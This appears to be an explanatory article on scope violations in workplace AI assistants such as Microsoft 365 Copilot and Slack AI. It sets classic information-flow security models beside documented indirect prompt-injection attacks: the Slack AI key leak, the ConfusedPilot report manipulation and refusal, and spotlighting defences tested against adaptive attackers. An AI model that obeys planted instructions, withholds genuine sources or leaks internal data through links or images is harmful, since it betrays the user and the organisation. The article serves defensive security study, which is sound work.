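# Scope violations in workplace AI assistants that combine external and internal data

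## How a workplace assistant handles external and internal content

A workplace assistant is an AI system that answers an employee's questions from the organisation's own emails, files and chats. Examples include Microsoft 365 Copilot, which runs inside Microsoft's office programs such as Word and PowerPoint, and ChatGPT with OpenAI's Company Knowledge plugin. These systems also read external content, which is text that an outsider could have written, such as a web page, an incoming email or a submitted form. A single answer may draw on both external content and internal data, which are files, messages and records meant only for people inside the organisation. A scope violation occurs when external content causes the assistant to use or disclose internal data without the user's consent.

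Suppose Ana works in purchasing at a manufacturing company. A supplier has emailed her an offer for next year's machine parts. Her department's budget is a spreadsheet marked Confidential that lists the highest price the company will accept and the prices it pays the supplier's competitors. Ana asks the assistant to compare the offer with the budget. Companies buy these assistants for requests like this, and Ana isn't being careless by making it.

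### The search

The assistant relies on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The model was not trained on Ana's budget, so the assistant has to find the relevant text first. According to Microsoft, Copilot takes the user's prompt and looks for related material through Microsoft Graph, the interface to a company's emails, chats and documents. It adds what it finds to the prompt, sends the enlarged prompt to the model and returns the response to the app.

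The general name for this arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation: a system searches a store of documents and hands the model the relevant passages to use in its answer. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who used Wikipedia as the store and cut it into 21 million passages of up to 100 words. Their retriever turned each passage z into a list of numbers d(z) and the question x into another list q(x), and ranked the passages by

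p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x)),

so that a passage scored well if its numbers lined up with those of the question. A second network then wrote the answer. To combine the question with a passage, the researchers simply joined the two texts end to end.

That formula does not depend on who wrote the passage. This mattered little when the store was a single encyclopedia, but anyone who has the address can add to a mailbox. Although commercial assistants may rank items differently, any search by relevance will favour the supplier's email because it is about exactly what Ana asked.

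The assistant may also search the web. According to Microsoft, Copilot composes a query of a few words and sends it to the Bing search service with the user's and the company's identifiers removed. The query never includes an entire internal file, but a file can inform it if the user names the file or has it open. In Microsoft's example, an employee asks for a summary of an internal strategy document on clean energy and asks whether Fabrikam, a fictitious company, has announced a similar approach. Copilot identifies "clean energy policy" as a theme of the document, includes the phrase in the web query, and compares the results with the internal strategy. Copilot is therefore designed to handle requests that combine internal and external data. Microsoft has since replaced Copilot's separate Work and Web tabs with one switch for work data, called Work IQ, which is on by default for people with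 the Copilot add-on licence. Microsoft says that when the switch is on, Copilot can refer to work data alongside attachments and web information.

Answering Ana's question doesn't require a web search because the offer is already in her mailbox. If an administrator turned off web access, the offer would still be there.

### Permissions, labels and rules

The permission check at retrieval limits the assistant to company documents that the asking user may already open. Microsoft applies this check to Copilot, and OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT* describes the same limit for its plugin, which retrieves only what the connected source already allows the member to see. If Ana may not open the board's memo about buying the supplier outright, the model never receives it, so no prompt from Ana or anyone else can extract it from the context.

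The offer and the budget both correctly pass the permission checks, because Ana may open her own mail and helps to maintain the budget. But each check covers only one person and one item, and the risk here comes from combining two items. The supplier has no permission to open the budget, yet the assistant, which works with Ana's permissions, now holds it together with the supplier's text. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, similarly warns that an attacker without high privileges can plant instructions in a document of low classification, and the model may still carry them out. In the 1970s, long before language models, computer scientists formally distinguished between who may open an item and where its contents may go afterwards.

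The budget's Confidential mark is a sensitivity label, which an organisation can apply to a file or email and attach rules and encryption to. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* compares it to a stamp. The label is stored in clear text in the file's metadata and stays with the file wherever someone saves it. An organisation can also apply a label with no protection settings, just to show people how sensitive an item is. If the label does encrypt the file, Microsoft requires the user to have two usage rights, VIEW and EXTRACT, before Copilot may summarise the contents. Ana, who edits the budget, would normally have both. Copilot also displays the highest-priority label among the data it returns, so Ana can see that her answer is confidential. Displaying the label doesn't limit how the supplier's text can affect the budget once the model has both.

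An administrator can go further with a data loss prevention (DLP) rule, which blocks the use or sending of content that matches a label or a pattern. Microsoft explains that when such a rule covers a label, Copilot does not use the content of items with that label in its response, although it may still cite them. A rule covering Confidential files would keep the budget away from the supplier's text, but it would also prevent Ana from getting her comparison, which is probably why a company would hesitate to set it. In Microsoft's example, the fictitious company Contoso has five labels and blocks Copilot from using the content of items marked Personal or Highly Confidential. Items marked Confidential stay available, so Copilot could still use Ana's budget at Contoso.

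DLP rules that look for patterns, such as card or passport numbers, examine what the user types into the prompt. Ana typed a harmless request, and the rules do not look for these patterns in the supplier's email.

### One context

The remaining items go into the context, which is all the text the model can read when it writes an answer. Ana's context holds the developer's standing instructions, her question, the offer, the budget and the earlier conversation. Lewis and colleagues had their generator read the question with one passage at a time and then combined the resulting probabilities. Today's assistants usually put the passages in the context together, which lets the model compare them.

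If the supplier is honest, the model compares the prices and delivery dates in the offer with the budget and gives Ana a useful table. But the offer could also contain an instruction, perhaps in a part of the email that Ana would not see, to pass on the buyer's price limit. A human assistant would notice that the supplier has no authority to give this instruction, but the model has no reliable way to recognize that. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current models do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. They only predict the next token from all the tokens so far.

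The title refers to an older attack on databases, in which an outsider types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem by passing the form's contents to the database separately from the command, as a parameter, so that the database engine can never interpret them as an instruction. Language models have no equivalent of the parameter. Developers can mark off the supplier's text, or train the model to give it less weight, and both make an attack harder. But David C argues that these methods impose a distinction that does not exist in the underlying technology, and that developers may never fix the problem as completely as programmers fixed the database one. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, also attributes the problem to generative models combining the channel for data with the channel for instructions.

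In an attack called indirect prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and described several ways to deliver the instructions. An attacker can leave them on a public page for a search to retrieve, or send them directly to the target, for instance by email. Ana's case is of the second kind. NIST observes that such attacks often harm the system's own user, who in this case had only asked a question.

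Vendors try to catch planted instructions before the model acts on them. Microsoft runs classifiers, programs trained to recognise injected text, at several layers of Copilot. A classifier estimates how likely a text is to be an attack, which is difficult with business email because ordinary offers are full of requests to confirm, forward or reply. Microsoft (2025) therefore pairs these probabilistic defences with deterministic ones, such as blocking known methods of getting data out, regardless of how the attack is worded.

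### The answer and the ways out

After the model has written its answer, Copilot processes the text again before the app displays it to Ana. Microsoft says this processing includes further calls to Microsoft Graph, responsible AI checks, reviews for security, compliance and privacy, and generating commands for the app.

The outgoing channel matters at this step. It is any route by which data can leave, such as a web request, a loaded image or a saved file. Displaying an answer can open such a route. If the answer contains an image hosted on someone else's server, the app may contact that server to fetch it, and the request can carry a few words or figures. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) counts any tool that can make a web request as a possible route, and even a link that the assistant offers to the user. The web search query is also a route, but a narrow one, because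 it goes to Bing and not to the supplier.

Microsoft requires the user to start or approve actions that could send content out, such as an email, so Copilot should not be able to email the budget to the supplier unless Ana agrees. A leak through an image that loads while the app displays the page is harder to prevent, because Ana has no chance to refuse. She does not even have to open the supplier's email, because the assistant fetches it for her. Security researchers call an attack zero-click when the victim does not have to open or click anything the attacker sent.

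### What counts as a scope violation

The definition of a scope violation depends largely on consent. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), which introduced the term, requires that the attacker's instructions make the model attend to trusted data without the user's explicit consent. Ana consented to some use of internal data when she asked the assistant to read the budget in the light of the offer, and the supplier's prices rightly affect the answer about the budget. Having both texts in one context is therefore not enough for a violation, since every mixed query would then be one. A violation occurs if the supplier's text, rather than Ana's request, determines which internal data the assistant uses or where those data go.

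On this reading, a scope violation can occur without any data leaving the company. Suppose the offer leads the assistant to look up the competitors' contracts and slant its recommendation against them. The assistant has then used internal data on an outsider's instruction, even if only Ana reads the answer. Other cases are less clear. An offer might invite the buyer to consider maintenance costs over five years, and the assistant might respond by fetching the company's repair records. Ana could well be pleased, but whether she consented depends on how broadly one reads her original question, which is hard for software to judge.

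Other failures can look similar. A colleague of Ana's might ask about salaries and receive figures from a personnel file because somebody once shared the file with the whole company. The permission check worked as configured, and no outsider's text influenced the answer. The file was shared too widely, and the company can correct this by narrowing access to it. If the company did have a DLP rule against processing Confidential items, the assistant might still summarise the budget for Ana, because of a fault or because the rule does not cover the place where she keeps the file. (Microsoft's rule for labelled files covers only those in SharePoint Online and OneDrive for Business, its two online file stores.) The company's policy would have failed to prevent the summary, but Ana was entitled to open the budget and no outsider influenced the answer.

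These failures can still make a scope violation worse. The assistant can fetch any file the user can open, so sharing a file too widely can put it within reach of a planted instruction. When a rule fails to run, the assistant may also bring a file into its context that the rule would have kept out.

### Three conditions for a leak

Internal data can reach an outsider by this route only if three things are present together: external content that the model reads, internal data that it can use, and an outgoing channel. Willison, a software developer who writes on AI security, calls them untrusted content, private data and the ability to communicate externally. He advises people who combine tools themselves never to put all three together.

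The conditions make a leak possible but not certain. The model may ignore the planted sentence, a classifier may catch it, or Ana may notice something odd in the answer. Models also don't behave the same way every time, so an attempt that fails once may succeed later.

Removing any one condition prevents this kind of leak, but some removals leave Ana with a much less useful assistant than others. Without the supplier's email or the budget, the assistant cannot make the comparison. Without an outgoing channel, it can still answer her, and a planted instruction can distort the answer but cannot cause the budget to be sent to the supplier. Vendors have understandably worked mostly on the channel. Willison, who has collected dozens of reported attacks on AI products, finds that the companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the particular route the data had taken. Such a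 fix leaves the external content and the internal data in the same context, and it works only as long as nobody finds another route.

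## Access control and information flow, 1973 to 1989

Computer scientists understood the weakness of closing one route at a time by the early 1970s, when many customers shared one large computer and ran programs that other people had written. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives data to such a program, called a service. The operating system already keeps the service from reaching anything the customer has not granted it, but the service can still pass the granted data to whoever owns the service. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. A leak generally leaves no sign, unlike bad work, which gives the customer wrong results as evidence.

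A service can leak data to its owner by writing it to a file in the owner's directory, sending a message to another program, or keeping the data in its own memory until the owner calls. It can also hide a few bits in the bill for its work, because the owner must get a copy. Or it can vary how heavily it uses the disk, so that another program on the same machine can detect a signal in the system's changing speed. Lampson called this last route a covert channel, meaning one not intended to carry information, and doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. An image that loads inside an assistant's answer is more like the bill than a covert channel, because the app is supposed to fetch it.

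Lampson proposed that a confined program should keep no information between calls, and that any program it calls should also be confined unless the customer trusts that program. The customer should also determine what goes into channels such as the bill, for instance by calculating the charge from published prices. If full control is impractical, the customer can instead limit how much information a channel carries. Keeping Copilot's web queries short limits them in this way.

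Ana is in the position of Lampson's customer, and the assistant is her service. Lampson worried that the service's owner would get the customer's data, but the person who wants Ana's data is a supplier who only sent her an email.

### Secrecy levels

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, approached the problem from military practice, where documents have classifications and people have clearances. In their model a subject S is a running program that acts for a user, and an object O is a file or other item. S may have access to O only if

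clearance(S) ≥ classification(O) and needs(S) ⊇ categories(O),

where the second condition means that S has a recognised need to know about every subject area attached to O. They proved that if a system starts in a state where every current access meets both conditions, and it grants only new accesses that meet them, it stays in such a state.

A permission check at retrieval limits which files a user can open, but Bell and LaPadula had already noticed that secrets can still leak through files the user is allowed to read. A program with permission to append text to a file could add information more secret than the file's classification. A reader with a low clearance could then legitimately open the file and learn the secret.

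To prevent this, the second volume of the series introduced the *-property (pronounced "star property"), a further rule that whatever a program writes to must have at least as high a level as whatever it reads. The third volume, *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974), explained why. A program that can read a secret file and write to a less secret one at the same time might copy from the first to the second. The system's record of the second file's level would then be wrong, and every later check would rely on it. The system should therefore refuse this combination of accesses, whether or not the program has misused it.

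Under this rule, an assistant that holds Ana's Confidential budget could not send anything to a web server, because outsiders can read what arrives there. In an example from Microsoft, Copilot reads an internal strategy document and then searches Bing for "clean energy policy". The rule would block that search too, although no attacker is involved.

### The rule for combined data

Most access controls of the time governed immediate access to a file and ignored the paths that a set of permitted accesses could open up, as Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, pointed out. Denning's model gives every item a security class. The notation A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B, and A ⊕ B is the class of anything computed from both. If a program computes a result from inputs a₁ to aₙ and puts it in b, the model requires

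class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b).

Denning showed that, under a few mild assumptions, the security classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a least upper bound. This is the lowest class into which information from both may flow, and it is the class that the combining operator ⊕ produces. ⊕ gives the higher of the two classes if they are levels such as secret and top secret, and their union if they are sets of properties. In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and a combination of medical and financial information may go only to a place marked for both.

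The same structure works for lists of named readers. Let the class of an item be the set of people who may not read it. Combining two items takes the union of the excluded people, which leaves as readers only those who may read both. A result may therefore go only to a destination whose readers may all read every input:

readers(destination) ⊆ readers(input 1) ∩ … ∩ readers(input n).

Suppose Ana, her colleague Ben and the finance chief may read the budget, while Ana and the supplier may read the email. Then

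{Ana, Ben, finance chief} ∩ {Ana, supplier} = {Ana},

and only Ana may receive the comparison. The assistant may show it on her screen. It may not put any part of it in a request to the supplier's server, because the supplier may not read the budget. It makes no difference whether the request would come from an image, a link or some technique that nobody has thought of yet, since the rule depends only on who can read the destination.

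The permission check looks at one item at a time, so it never compares the two lists of readers. Denning concluded that a practical system needs to control both access and flow, because the right to read information is separate from the right to pass it on.

### Integrity and the confused deputy

If the offer had been on a public web page, everyone could read it, and the intersection would be the budget's readers. A public page poses the least risk to secrecy of any input, but it may contain planted instructions, so a second kind of label has to record how far to trust an item.

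*Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977) supplied an integrity model by reversing the rules of the secrecy model. Its best-known policy, strict integrity, forbids a program to read anything less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy. Another, the low-water-mark policy, lets a program read anything but lowers the program's level to that of the least trustworthy item it has read. Combined data therefore takes the highest secrecy level and the lowest integrity level among its inputs.

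Ana's comparison is as confidential as the budget and only as trustworthy as the supplier's email. The email's trustworthiness matters if the offer leads the assistant to look up competitors' contracts and slant its recommendation. The reader rule could allow the answer because only Ana sees it, but an integrity rule would be violated because a supplier's text had directed a search of company files. Strict integrity would prevent an assistant with Ana's level of trust from reading the email at all. The low-water-mark policy suits her better because the assistant could read the email and show her a table, but could not afterwards fetch more files or send messages on her authority. Some research designs from 2025 and 2026 apply such rules to language models.

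*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case of the same mixing of authority. About eleven years earlier, Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler with special permission to write to its own directory, where it kept statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

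It is hard to say which part was at fault. Hardy considers making the compiler reject names in that directory, but some users might have good reason to write there, and a list of forbidden names would need a new entry for each sensitive file added. The underlying problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its licence and the user, and could not indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but then found that some applications needed more than two.

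Hardy's remedy is the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user who wants output in a file must give the compiler a capability for that file, and so cannot direct the output to a file that the user may not write to. The supplier in Ana's case likewise has no right to open the budget and can only mention it to an assistant that has Ana's rights. If her request gave the assistant capabilities for only the offer, the budget and her screen, the assistant could not open the competitors' contracts, whatever text the offer contained.

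That would be a considerable improvement, but the offer could still distort what the assistant did with the budget. Hardy's compiler also had an advantage over a language model, because a programmer could find the separate lines that wrote the statistics and the debugging output and give each the right capability. A model has no separate lines of code for handling Ana's request and the supplier's text.

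### Rising labels and declassification

The reader rule soon blocks sharing that nobody at the company would mind. Ana may want to send the comparison to Ben, who already works on the budget, but the rule forbids it because Ben is not among the email's readers. If she uses the comparison in a report, the report and any summary of it inherit the restriction. Each new input can remove readers from the set but never add any.

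Denning describes working systems that raise labels in this way. In ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system, the class of a process rose with the classes of the files it opened and never fell. A file likewise keeps its high class even after someone replaces its secret contents with harmless ones. Raising a file's label can also lock out a person who was using it, and a program could leak information by making a file disappear as a signal. Over time, such a system restricts nearly everything that anyone has worked on.

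Organisations therefore need declassification, a decision to let information go somewhere the rule would not allow. Bell included an early form of it by exempting trusted subjects from the *-property if somebody had shown that they would not mix information in the way the rule was meant to prevent. Bell and LaPadula proved that a system remains secure when somebody lowers a file's classification, but security in their model means only that everyone with access has a sufficient clearance. Relabelling a secret file as unclassified meets this condition whatever the file contains, so the proof doesn't show whether the file should be declassified.

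Ana can't do her job without declassifying some information. When she accepts an offer, the supplier learns that its price was within her limit. Denning calls this an implicit flow. The instruction "if the price is below the limit, accept" doesn't copy the limit, but its outcome depends on it. A refusal also conveys information. No company would stop its purchasing staff from placing orders for this reason, and Ana can judge how much an acceptance reveals.

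It would be much riskier to let the assistant make that judgement. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, an article on a confidentiality policy from the financial industry, stresses the difference between people and the programs they run. An organisation trusts a person with top secret clearance to write unclassified documents without leaking anything. It can't trust every program that runs with that person's privileges in the same way, because a program may contain hostile code the person doesn't know about. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email deserves about as much trust as such a program. If the assistant needs Ana's approval to send a message, she decides what to declassify, which is reasonable if she can see what the message contains.

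### Why a language model is hard to track

Labels would rise more slowly if software could tell which inputs a result had used, and with ordinary programs it often can. In the statement d := a + b × c, the inputs are explicit, so a compiler can work out class(a) ⊕ class(b) ⊕ class(c) and check that information of that class may flow into d. For an "if" statement, it also checks that the condition may flow into everything the statement might change. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Dorothy and Peter Denning, 1977) described how a compiler can use such checks to prove that a program's supposedly nonconfidential results do not depend on confidential input. For instance, the compiler could prove that salaries do not affect the list of public holidays that a payroll program prints.

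A language model offers nothing comparable to work with. If the context consists of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the model chooses each token yₜ of its answer according to

p(yₜ | x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

In Denning's definition information flows whenever one item affects the value of another, and here any x may affect any y. An analysis of the network's arithmetic would correctly report that the whole answer depends on the whole context. The only label that is certain to be safe is therefore

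class(yₜ) = class(x₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(xₙ),

which is the same for every word.

This is often far too cautious, but it is difficult to do better. For example, Ana's answer might include the sentence "Delivery takes six weeks." The offer contains the same information, but the model may have mentioned it only because the budget contains a deadline. A search for copied passages would miss that connection. If the sentence reappeared when the question was run again without the budget, this would be some evidence that the budget hadn't influenced it. It would not be proof, since a budget with different figures might have led the model to leave the sentence out.

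### The Chinese Wall

A company that can't trace influence inside the context can still control what enters it. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised a rule that financial firms followed to stop analysts from using inside knowledge of one company to advise its competitor. The firm puts all its information about a company into one dataset and groups the datasets of competing companies into a conflict of interest class. A new analyst may open any dataset. After reading about Oil Company A, the analyst may open Bank A's dataset but not Oil Company B's. What an analyst may open therefore depends on what they have already read.

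The system grants a request if, for every item the analyst has already read, the new item either belongs to the same company or falls in a different conflict class. Applying this rule requires a record of who has read what, so Brewer and Nash add a table with a row for every user and a column for every item. Neither Bell and LaPadula's rule, which compares a clearance with a classification, nor the permission check, which looks up a list of readers, depends on what the person has already read.

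For a workplace assistant, one could treat external content and internal data as the two sides of a single conflict class. Once the assistant had opened either the supplier's email or the budget, it would be unable to open the other. This source separation keeps one query from drawing on both, though Ana would still have permission to open each item.

It is less clear how long the system should keep a record of what someone has read. Brewer and Nash attach the record to the human user, because an analyst with a separate record for each program could read about both oil companies by using two programs. Under that approach, one email from a supplier would permanently shut Ana out of the company's files. Sandhu makes a related criticism of a second rule in their model, which is meant to stop information from passing between analysts through a shared dataset. Under this rule, anyone who has read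 the confidential files of two companies can no longer write anything. Sandhu instead applies the restriction on writing to each session and the programs running in it. An analyst with two clients can then work for one in the morning and the other in the afternoon, while the system keeps a permanent record of what the analyst has read and still refuses access to the files of either client's competitors.

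A limit on the session also suits assistants, because the danger is that the supplier's text will steer the model. Ana's own memory of the email does no harm. But a single query counts as a session only if the assistant starts it with an empty context, and chats normally carry earlier messages forward. Ana might ask for a summary of the offer and then, in a second query, for the main figures in the budget. The second query retrieves only internal data, but the context still contains the summary, which may include a planted instruction.

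Denning gives a small example of this failure. A program runs as two processes in sequence. The second starts with an empty record of what has influenced it, but a variable left behind by the first still reveals a secret. Lampson's condition that a confined program keep nothing between calls would prevent this. A company that separates sources by query must therefore either ensure that nothing passes from one query to the next or extend the wall to the entire conversation and any notes or files the assistant saves from it.

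Either way, Ana doesn't get her comparison. Brewer and Nash considered comparisons between competitors important, and recognised that their rule also prevents an analyst from making them. They therefore allowed unrestricted access to sanitised information, which disguises the company it came from. They assumed that adequate disguise was possible, and reported that firms had found it so in practice. In Ana's case, sanitising the offer would mean removing instructions instead of disguising names. Software could extract the price and the delivery date from the offer and put only these two values into the context with the budget. A price can be false, but it can't contain instructions for the assistant. Ana can achieve much the same by reading the offer herself and typing the price into a question about the budget. Neither method helps her much with twenty pages of contract terms, because she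 wants the assistant to examine the supplier's exact wording.

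## 2023 and 2024: inherited permissions and the first demonstrated leaks

### The promise at launch

On 16 March 2023 Microsoft announced Copilot for its office programs, which it was testing with 20 customers. Microsoft 365 customers had already set permissions for their files and mailboxes. Microsoft promised that Copilot would automatically inherit each company's security, compliance and privacy policies. In answers for administrators published the same day, Microsoft (2023) said that a company's permissions "will ensure" that data do not unintentionally leak between users and groups.

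In its 2024 documentation Microsoft had softened this to "can help ensure". It mainly promised that Copilot "only surfaces organizational data to which individual users have at least view permissions". A junior employee therefore can't use Copilot to read the board's minutes unless the company already lets that employee open them. Microsoft reminded customers that this depends on their own settings, including any access they give outsiders through shared channels in Teams, its chat program. Copilot can also surface files that a company has shared too widely.

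The promise covers only who may read an item, not who wrote it or what effect its text may have on other data in the same answer, so Ana's case does not break it.

Microsoft separately said that prompts, retrieved data and responses stay within the Microsoft 365 service, except for web searches and optional plugins. When Copilot uses a plugin, it sends a query that may draw on the user's prompt, earlier conversations and any data the user can open. Microsoft advised customers to check each plugin's privacy terms.

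In the same documentation, Microsoft said that it had designed Copilot to protect against prompt injections, but it described these attacks as prompts that a user writes to make the model break its rules. That description covers an employee who misuses the assistant, but not a supplier who never types anything into it.

### Instructions in retrieved text

Greshake and colleagues had already described the second kind of attacker in their 2023 paper on indirect prompt injection. The paper gave the first systematic account of what planted text could do, from stealing information to making a service unusable. They tested their attacks on Microsoft's search chatbot Bing Chat, on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, and on mock assistants they had built.

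The mock assistants ran on OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. They had tools for searching the web, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and saving notes, but every tool returned prepared content, so no message reached a real person. In the test closest to a workplace assistant, an incoming email made the assistant read the user's address book and forward the harmful message to the contacts. The assistant had no check for whether an instruction came from the user or the email. This was a scope violation by the definition used for Ana's case, because an outsider's text determined how the assistant used internal data.

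The researchers tested Bing Chat through a sidebar in Microsoft's browser that let it read the page a user had open. They hid instructions in pages stored on their own computer to keep them off the public web. Bing Chat had a filter that ended the conversation when a user typed certain known attacks, but the same attacks worked when they arrived in a page, apparently because the filter didn't check text from outside the conversation. In one test, the chatbot got a user to give a name and then offered a link designed to pass it to the attacker. A permission check would have made no difference because the user had provided the name.

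The attack on GitHub Copilot was much less reliable. It worked in small examples but lost most of its effect in larger programs, because Copilot selects which pieces of code the model sees.

Greshake and colleagues showed that the attack was possible in real products. They reported that their planted instructions often worked at the first attempt, but they did not measure success rates. They also had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, so their results did not show whether the attack could reach a company's files.

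They doubted that filters would solve the problem. A simple filter may miss encoded instructions, while a model that can decode them may follow them itself. In one test, Bing Chat decoded a disguised instruction and acted on it.

### A public message and a private key

In August 2024 a security company demonstrated a leak in Slack AI, which businesses were already using. Slack AI answers questions about messages in Slack, a workplace chat service. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2024) describes the assistant as a search over the public and private data that the user can access.

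PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack on a developer who keeps an API key, a password for programs, in a private channel with no other members. An attacker in the same workspace posts an instruction in a new public channel. When the developer asks Slack AI for the key, it retrieves both the key and the instruction. It then gives the developer a link disguised as a routine login request, and clicking the link sends the key to the attacker's server.

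The permission check worked correctly but did not prevent this leak. The developer could read the private message, and Slack lets every member search all public channels, including those they haven't joined. The attacker could not open the private channel and didn't need to know what the key was. Denning's rule for combined data would have allowed Slack AI to show the key to the developer but not to send it to a server that the attacker reads.

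Slack AI cited only the private channel, so its citations did not alert the developer to the attacker's message. That message did not appear on the first page of search results either. The developer could still have caught the attack by inspecting the link before clicking it. Because the leak required that click, it was not a zero-click attack. In a second test, which produced a link to a fraudulent page, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel.

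PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August. Five days later Slack called the evidence insufficient and said it was "intended behavior" that all members of a workspace can view messages in its public channels. Slack was right about access to the public message, but PromptArmor had complained about that message's effect on an answer drawn from a private channel. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. Slack (2024) then acknowledged that someone with an account in the workspace could, in "very limited and specific circumstances", trick users into giving up certain data. It had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data, and it did not explain what the patch changed.

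SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* treats the attacker as an insider, which is accurate for the case PromptArmor tested, where a colleague wrote the planted message. But on 14 August, Slack AI began including uploaded files in its answers. PromptArmor pointed out that an employee might download an outsider's document with hidden instructions and upload it to Slack. PromptArmor considered this attack highly likely to work but had finished its tests before the change.

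### A colleague's false report

In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) explicitly assumed that the attacker is an insider, an employee who may save a document on the company's shared drive but has no access to the victim's other documents. They thought vendors had concentrated on outside attackers and neglected insiders. The title refers to Hardy's confused deputy, because the attacker uses Copilot's authority to influence what a colleague reads.

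The researchers tested Microsoft's Copilot with files in SharePoint. In their main example, a sales manager wrote a report showing that sales had grown, and a saleswoman added a false report showing that they had fallen. At first this did little harm, because when an executive asked about sales, Copilot presented both reports with links, and the executive could see that they conflicted.

These safeguards failed when the false report also contained instructions. Copilot then left out the genuine report, and with a further instruction it left out the citation as well. Both failures occurred because the model received the documents and the executive's question as one text. In a third attack, the false report included a warning that its contents were confidential. Copilot applied the warning to the whole topic and refused to answer even from the genuine report, so a junior employee could use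 a confidentiality protection to block information from an executive.

Two more attacks exploited Copilot's search index, which it updates only periodically. Copilot continued to use a genuine document's contents for about 164 seconds after the document was deleted, and for about 183 seconds when only the text was removed. RoyChowdhury and colleagues argue that this delay also weakens the permission check. If an owner shares a confidential file by mistake and withdraws access before anyone opens it, Copilot may already have indexed the file and could reveal it for a short time afterwards.

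The same indexing delayed the first three attacks, which took between 74 seconds and about 12 minutes to affect an answer. The study does not report how often the attacks succeeded. The false sales report did not cause any data to leave the company. An outsider might achieve a similar effect by getting a document onto the shared drive, but the researchers did not test this.

Ignoring every instruction in a retrieved document would also make the assistant less useful. RoyChowdhury and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks for a sales report summarised according to a tutorial. To do this, the assistant has to follow the tutorial's instructions.

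### Marking outside text

The first widely used guard was meant to help the model recognise which text came from outside. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) described three ways to do this. The simplest, delimiting, puts special marks before and after the outside text. Datamarking repeats a mark throughout the text, such as in place of every space. Encoding rewrites the whole text in a scheme such as base64, which uses only letters, digits and a few symbols. In each case, the developer explains the marking in the model's standing instructions and tells it not to obey anything in the marked text.

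The Microsoft researchers tested spotlighting on 1,000 artificial documents, each of which contained an instruction to abandon the task and return a single keyword. Without protection, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instruction in roughly 50 to 60 per cent of the documents it was asked to summarise. Delimiting cut the rate by about half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1 per cent, and encoding reduced it to zero. When the model was asked to answer questions about a document instead, the rate was 8.0 per cent with datamarking and 1.8 per cent with encoding.

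Datamarking did not reduce the model's accuracy on four standard language tests, but encoding did, because GPT-3.5 Turbo made mistakes decoding the text. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended encoding only for the most capable models of the time, such as GPT-4, and datamarking for the rest.

These reductions were large, but the attack was simple. The researchers counted it as successful only if the model abandoned the user's task completely. If an assistant gave Ana a correct comparison but also sent the budget to the supplier, the attack would not count as successful. The researchers also tried a broader measure that counted any visible effect on the answer, and spotlighting produced the same trend.

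They advised against delimiting in practice because an attacker who learned the marks could imitate them. For datamarking they suggested choosing a new marker for each request. If the marker has k characters drawn at random from a set of N, the chance of guessing it is

1 / Nᵏ.

With five characters from a set of 32, the odds are about one in 34 million, so it is very hard for an attacker to pass off planted text as unmarked. But the model can still read the marked text and may follow a persuasive instruction in it.

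Hines and colleagues acknowledged this limit and said that spotlighting was "not perfectly secure". They compared language models with early telephone networks, which carried control tones and voices on the same line, so some callers could make free calls by imitating the tones. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, but language models still lack one.

### Attackers who adapt

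A test with a fixed set of attacks can overstate how well a guard works. Let s(x) be the probability that a planted text x succeeds. A test on n prepared texts estimates the average,

(s(x₁) + … + s(xₙ)) / n,

while an attacker who can revise the text looks for the x with the highest s(x). Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that small changes to an attack could defeat many defences that had done well on their fixed tests.

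Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested spotlighting against both fixed and adaptive attacks. Fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1 per cent of the time, but a program that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Competition participants also produced 265 successful attacks. Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as the use of delimiters, the form its inventors had advised against, so the result is weaker evidence about datamarking.

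A public contest that began on 9 December 2024 tested a stronger version, with random delimiters and a random marker between words. Participants attacked a simulated email assistant (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025, *LLMail-Inject*). In one scenario the user asked about a quarterly budget, and the attacker had to make the assistant send out a profit forecast from another email. Participants knew how each defence worked but not the exact markers.

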